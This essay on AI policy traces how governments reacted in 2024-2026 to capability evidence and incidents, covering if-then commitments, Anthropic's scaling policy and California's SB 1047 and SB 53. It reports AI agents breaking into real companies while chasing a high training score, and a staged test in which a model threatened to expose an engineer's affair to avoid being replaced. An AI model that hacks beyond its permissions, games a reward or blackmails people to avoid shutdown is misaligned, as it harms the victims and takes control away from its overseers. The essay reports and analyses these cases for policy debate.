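These were near misses, with real companies as victims but no reported deaths or lasting disruption. They met several of the eight conditions well. The disclosure was sudden, and nobody could dispute AI's role because the developers admitted it. But people outside the industry had little to see or feel. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face intrusion the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and the first responses came from others in the industry.

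On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal means of slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

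Nolan links the statement to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had become public a week earlier. The break-in can't be the whole explanation, because on June 4 Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause. It did so after finding that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, which is a capability indicator. The break-in probably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign the same statement.

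The companies also acted on their own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI added monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause a model automatically if they could not resolve the alert in that time. These steps were costly for companies preparing to sell shares to the public, but each company chose for itself when to stop and resume training.

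Gwern's prediction held up fairly well. Both companies traced the behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, described models trying to get a high score rather than pursuing a long-term scheme. That could be reassuring, since engineers can change how they train a model, but five state legislators wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that the incidents "should serve as a warning shot to us all".

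The five legislators had sponsored laws on advanced AI in New York, Illinois and California. New York and California passed theirs in 2025, before the break-ins, so some binding rules did not need such an incident. Yet in September 2026 the legislators, who expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, asked the companies to negotiate a voluntary pacing agreement among themselves, with outside verification. They also wanted government action, but they asked for the voluntary agreement first.

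### A resignation and a panic

Congress reacted most visibly to a post on X, rather than to OpenAI's disclosure seven weeks earlier. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up a stake in the company, wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. One Republican wanted a special session. A senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

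Coxon's warning was testimony, not a measurement or an accident, and it was persuasive because insiders were speaking against their own financial interest. It also came closer to Yudkowsky's fire alarm than any test result had, because it made it respectable to voice a fear that many politicians had thought eccentric.

The testimony and the incidents seem to have had different effects. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Semafor report that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bill that senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, likewise credits the insiders' warnings with reviving several older proposals, including one to require a human-operated "kill switch". But senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited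 the break-ins, which they said had "removed lingering doubts", when they pressed for a vote on their bill to have the government evaluate AI systems, which they had introduced almost a year earlier.

So testimony set off the rush, and the incidents gave legislators something concrete to cite. It is less clear whether the testimony would have worked without the incidents. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of AI and the pressure on staff to keep quiet, and Congress did little. By September 2026, models were far more capable and had broken into real companies, which may be why people listened. The election two months away may also have played a part.

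President Trump responded on September 14 with a series of posts calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax and comparing it to climate change and the investigation of his links to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, says this recast a long technical debate as a familiar partisan grievance. If that framing lasts, AI could become as polarised as nuclear power or guns.

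CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the House's six-week recess until it had passed safeguards. Johnson had warned against smothering innovation and planned no broad AI bill. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged that by September 16 the chance to act before the midterm elections had almost gone. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms concerned the electricity costs of AI. On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026) that their talks had stopped without an agreed text (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That was partly a failure of preparation in the policy stream, though opposition from the president and the House leadership would have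 been a serious obstacle to any text.

On the same day, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. The name suggests more than the accord contains, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

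The accord came fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, which suggests that the summer's events and the September alarm had some effect even on a president who denied the danger. It is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Signing voluntary commitments also let the White House respond without conceding that Congress should legislate.

### Harm that has already happened

The break-ins hurt nobody, so they can't show what an AI disaster would do. Two other cases involve deaths. A 14-year-old in Florida killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and a 16-year-old in California killed himself in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. The Florida family sued in October 2024 and the California family in August 2025, each alleging that a chatbot had contributed to the death. In May 2025, between the two lawsuits, New York passed a law on companion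 chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California passed one in October 2025, after both lawsuits. Both laws require operators to have procedures for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and to tell users that they are talking to a machine. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, also lets people sue over violations that injure them.

Binding rules followed within about a year of the first lawsuit, which supports the view that legislators act faster on harm than on test scores. The victims were identifiable, their parents campaigned, chat logs recorded what the software had written, and protecting children was already a popular cause with familiar remedies. But the laws address the harm that occurred and do nothing about a model that can hack into a bank. California's governor also vetoed a stricter bill that could have kept many chatbots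 away from minors on the same day he signed the companion-chatbot law.

In the other, far deadlier case, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children during the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

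No American law comparable to the chatbot statutes appears to have followed Minab. Many more people died there than in the chatbot cases, but investigators have not publicly settled what AI contributed, the military holds the evidence, and the victims' families cannot vote in the United States. The lack of a law is what we would expect if the attribution condition holds. But it may only reflect that governments at war rarely restrict their own weapons, with or without AI.

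### The voters and the new Congress

Most Americans already favoured AI regulation. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. A Pew Research Center report of April 2025 found that 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. This support put little pressure on Congress, because few people named AI when pollsters asked for the country's most important problem.

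AI mattered more to voters by November 2026. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills counted the same as one afraid of extinction. It also measured importance rather than support for any particular rule. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. The exit poll asked a different question from the 2025 polling, so comparing them can't show how much of the change was due to the break-ins.

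Democrats won both chambers, and AI became part of the contest to lead the party in the Senate. In a letter of November 19 (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), John Hickenlooper asked the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and his challenger Chris Van Hollen, to make AI safety one of three priorities, alongside affordability and accountability. Hickenlooper cited jobs, energy bills, water and experts' warnings of a catastrophe, but not the break-ins. Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations and legal liability for developers. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen did cite recent cyberattacks.

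Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats from January, by Hickenlooper's count. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards a light-touch law, which he would welcome. Unless Trump changes his mind again, a stricter law would need many Republican votes.

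## How strong must capability evidence be before governments act on it?

If the new Congress takes up AI in January, it will have to decide how much evidence would justify a rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

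The measurements are also harder to trust than case counts or ozone readings. A model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Benchmarks often overstate what a model can do in real work. But models have also become better at telling a test from ordinary use, so testers might miss a dangerous ability. An official therefore can't be sure whether a worrying score overstates or understates the danger.

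### Agreeing on the rule beforehand

Companies and governments can avoid part of the dilemma by settling their response before the evidence arrives. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if a model has a stated capability, then stated safeguards must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The main example concerns advice on weapons and has four steps:

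1. Name the dangerous capability. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that does catastrophic damage.
2. Find a test. Ideally, researchers would give novices the model and some basic equipment, then see whether they built the weapon more often than a control group. Nobody can do that safely, but researchers could set both groups harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. In 2024 most developers used far cheaper tests, such as asking the model questions about biology.
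3. Choose the result that acts as the trigger. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that safeguards fall due when tests suggest the capability is near.
4. Specify the safeguards. The developer may release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both has to delay.

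People who disagree about whether a capability will ever appear can accept the same commitment, because the doubters give up little beyond the cost of testing. But they may still disagree about what a test result means. A model that fails an easy biology exam probably can't replace a weapons expert, but passing doesn't show that it can. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading models now answer PhD-level science questions as well as experts do. Cheap tests can therefore no longer rule much out, and developers need slow, expensive ones to learn more.

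### Anthropic's case, and its own commitment

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act on this kind of evidence within eighteen months. In about a year, the best score on a set of real coding problems had risen from 2% to 49%, and on hard science questions from 39% to 77%, close to the human experts' 81%. The company conceded that uplift, the extra help a model gives someone who wants to do harm, was "still relatively small", so its case depended on the trend continuing and on the risk that governments would write worse rules in a hurry later. It proposed requiring companies to publish if-then policies and test results, with some way for others to verify them.

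The forecast about hacking was right, since Mythos Preview appeared almost exactly eighteen months later. By then, Anthropic had given up its own if-then commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provision for outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry.

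Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still tests its models and publishes more about them than before, but no test result automatically obliges it to stop training. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, people disputed whether Karnofsky's definition had ever meant that one company should pause alone. Karnofsky had warned that such commitments might be too hard to enforce on everyone, leaving only the responsible companies to keep them.

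The episode is a good argument for putting if-then commitments into law. When Anthropic endorsed a California bill in September 2025, it warned that developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete, as Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* reports. Five months later, Anthropic dropped the pledge, partly because of competition.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the evidence now justified binding rules. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed laws would probably have missed their target. Laws requiring companies to disclose their tests suited that stage. He argued that Mythos had since made the danger from hacking definite, and that governments should require the most capable models to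 pass technical tests, as aircraft must. The argument is strongest for hacking, since Amodei expected biological dangers to follow but could say only that they "may". Lawfare recommends reading his policy views with some scepticism, given the large commercial stake.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal to Congress from the same month, would make the largest developers test their models for risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. An independent evaluator would check the results. The framework lists several ways to let a government agency block or deter unsafe models. In one, the agency could act once an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe that the safeguards did not remove.

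A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn would require much stronger proof. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

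A test can show that a model can help with an attack, but it can rarely show that an attack is imminent. On a plain reading, even evidence as strong as the British results on Mythos Preview might have failed this standard. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and that evaluators could certify themselves. The rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators. Hashim attributes the draft to a company protecting itself from an executive branch that had targeted it. The export controls that the government imposed in June over a disputed jailbreak show why a developer would want a judge to review the evidence, but a judge could do that under a lower standard of proof. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the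 part of the draft that would override state laws.

### The case for waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that test results and forecasts are good enough for governments to act on. They argue that benchmarks measure a model in isolation, while harm depends on who uses it and what defences they meet. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so an email filter is a better place to stop the fraud. They also think estimates of catastrophic risk are too unreliable to guide policy. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions", they wrote in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes that passage and disputes it. Narayanan and Kapoor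 would rather governments aimed for resilience, with defences that limit the damage whatever its source.

Kapoor helped write the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. The report's account of the evaluation gap is close to their first objection, though contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it. The Mythos case partly supports their view, since officials responded to flaws in real software rather than to benchmark scores. But defenders had time to repair those flaws because the developer had tested the model before selling it. This kind of resilience depends on early evidence about capabilities, so it can't replace testing.

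Others would have governments wait for demonstrated harm. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Decent reasons for this view are that fraud and hacking are already illegal, that regulators often lack the information to write good rules in advance, and that small companies find compliance hardest to afford. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, also argue that delay does harm. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented.

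Waiting for demonstrated harm works well if the first harms are small enough for the law to catch up, as it did fairly quickly with companion chatbots, but badly if the first serious harm is a pandemic. Anyone who supports waiting in every case therefore has to believe that a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that smaller accidents will come first and people will recognise them.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research while they fought regulation. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen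 scientists behind a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose.

The comparison with tobacco is unfair to some of the people it is used against. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking killed people, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes. An argument can also be sound even if it benefits the company making it.

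The more useful part of the paper separates two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Some of these, especially outside assessments, would cost more than the paper acknowledges. Still, the seventeen scientists asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy, so the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, and mostly about when to restrict what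 companies may build or sell.

### Can a chatbot help a novice make a weapon?

Researchers have come closer to running Karnofsky's ideal test in biology than in any other field. In January 2024, RAND, a research organisation, reported on small teams that had planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts who graded the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The same month, OpenAI reported a study of 100 biologists and students answering questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference could have been due to chance. Both studies tested only what people could write down, which is very different from making a biological weapon.

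In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. In a real laboratory, the novices attempted harmless tasks resembling the steps of making a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group, but the difference was not significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though again not significantly. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study's estimate of AI's effect on a typical task ranges from modestly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

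Several developers had already added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues report, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The trial suggests that the danger from those models was smaller than many people had feared, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about benchmarks. The developers' doubt would have been a poor basis for banning a model. But the main drawback of the safeguards was that they refused some legitimate users' questions, and a company can reasonably accept that when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous. The novices did their laboratory work in the summer of 2025, and developers had released stronger models before the results appeared. A government that insisted on such a trial before acting would always be relying on evidence about older models.

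### Staged misbehaviour

Until the break-ins of 2026, most evidence that AI systems might deceive or resist people came from scenarios researchers had invented. In the best-known test, from May 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. After reading emails showing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, the model often threatened to reveal the affair.

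CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei described the demonstration, an internal evaluation of Anthropic's newest model, in a *New York Times* essay that June opposing a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI rules. The Senate removed the freeze by 99 votes to 1 in July, but opponents talked mostly about child safety and states' rights, so the test probably had little effect on the vote.

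California legislators took the risk of AI deception seriously but discounted evidence from staged tests. Their 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law exempts deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. Anthropic's 2026 framework proposes the same exemption for federal law.

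*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, compared studies of AI scheming with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which enthusiasts read too much into striking anecdotes and used weak controls. A model that finds emails about an affair and its own shutdown may simply be continuing an obvious plot. The objection that such tests are contrived seems valid against claims about how often or why models would behave this way, but not against the claim that they can. Carmakers also crash cars on purpose, but they know from real accidents which crashes to imitate. The 2026 break-ins gave AI researchers some real incidents to compare with their tests, though the models there were apparently pursuing a high score, not trying to avoid replacement.

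*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people writing if-then commitments in 2020 would have chosen apparent deception as a trigger for halting development. Models have since shown such behaviour, and companies have continued development. This may mean that people change their triggers once a model meets them, or that apparent deception was always too vague to be a trigger.

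### California's two attempts

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for yearly audits. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain (Waters, 2024, *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*). Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

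Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", as Casper and colleagues quote it, but he also agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it could miss a small model in a dangerous role while burdening harmless uses of a large one. Technology companies and prominent Democrats had lobbied against the bill, so his stated reasons may not be his only ones.

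Newsom then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) counted modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside observed harm. It argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The group wrote that evidence of weapons risks and of loss of control had grown in the three months since its draft. All three leaders also signed a 2025 version, in the journal *Science*, of the call for evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues had criticised, so at least some supporters of that call were not using it as an excuse for delay.

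Newsom signed SB 53 that September. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new model and protect whistleblowers. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

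The bill changed more than the evidence did between SB 1047 and SB 53, although models had improved and the experts' report gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign. Legislators left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and, in September, removed outside audits. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill's "legislative restraint", according to AINews' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. Most leading developers had already promised to do much of what SB 53 required. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern in other states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that followed industry practice became law. Capability evidence and an expert report were enough to make companies disclose what they do, which placed little burden on them, but no American legislature has yet accepted such evidence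 as grounds for stopping a model.

Anthropic welcomed SB 53 as a guarantee that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and less than eight weeks later Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause. This apparently did not break the law, because Anthropic had kept the pledge in a voluntary policy separate from the document it wrote to comply with SB 53.
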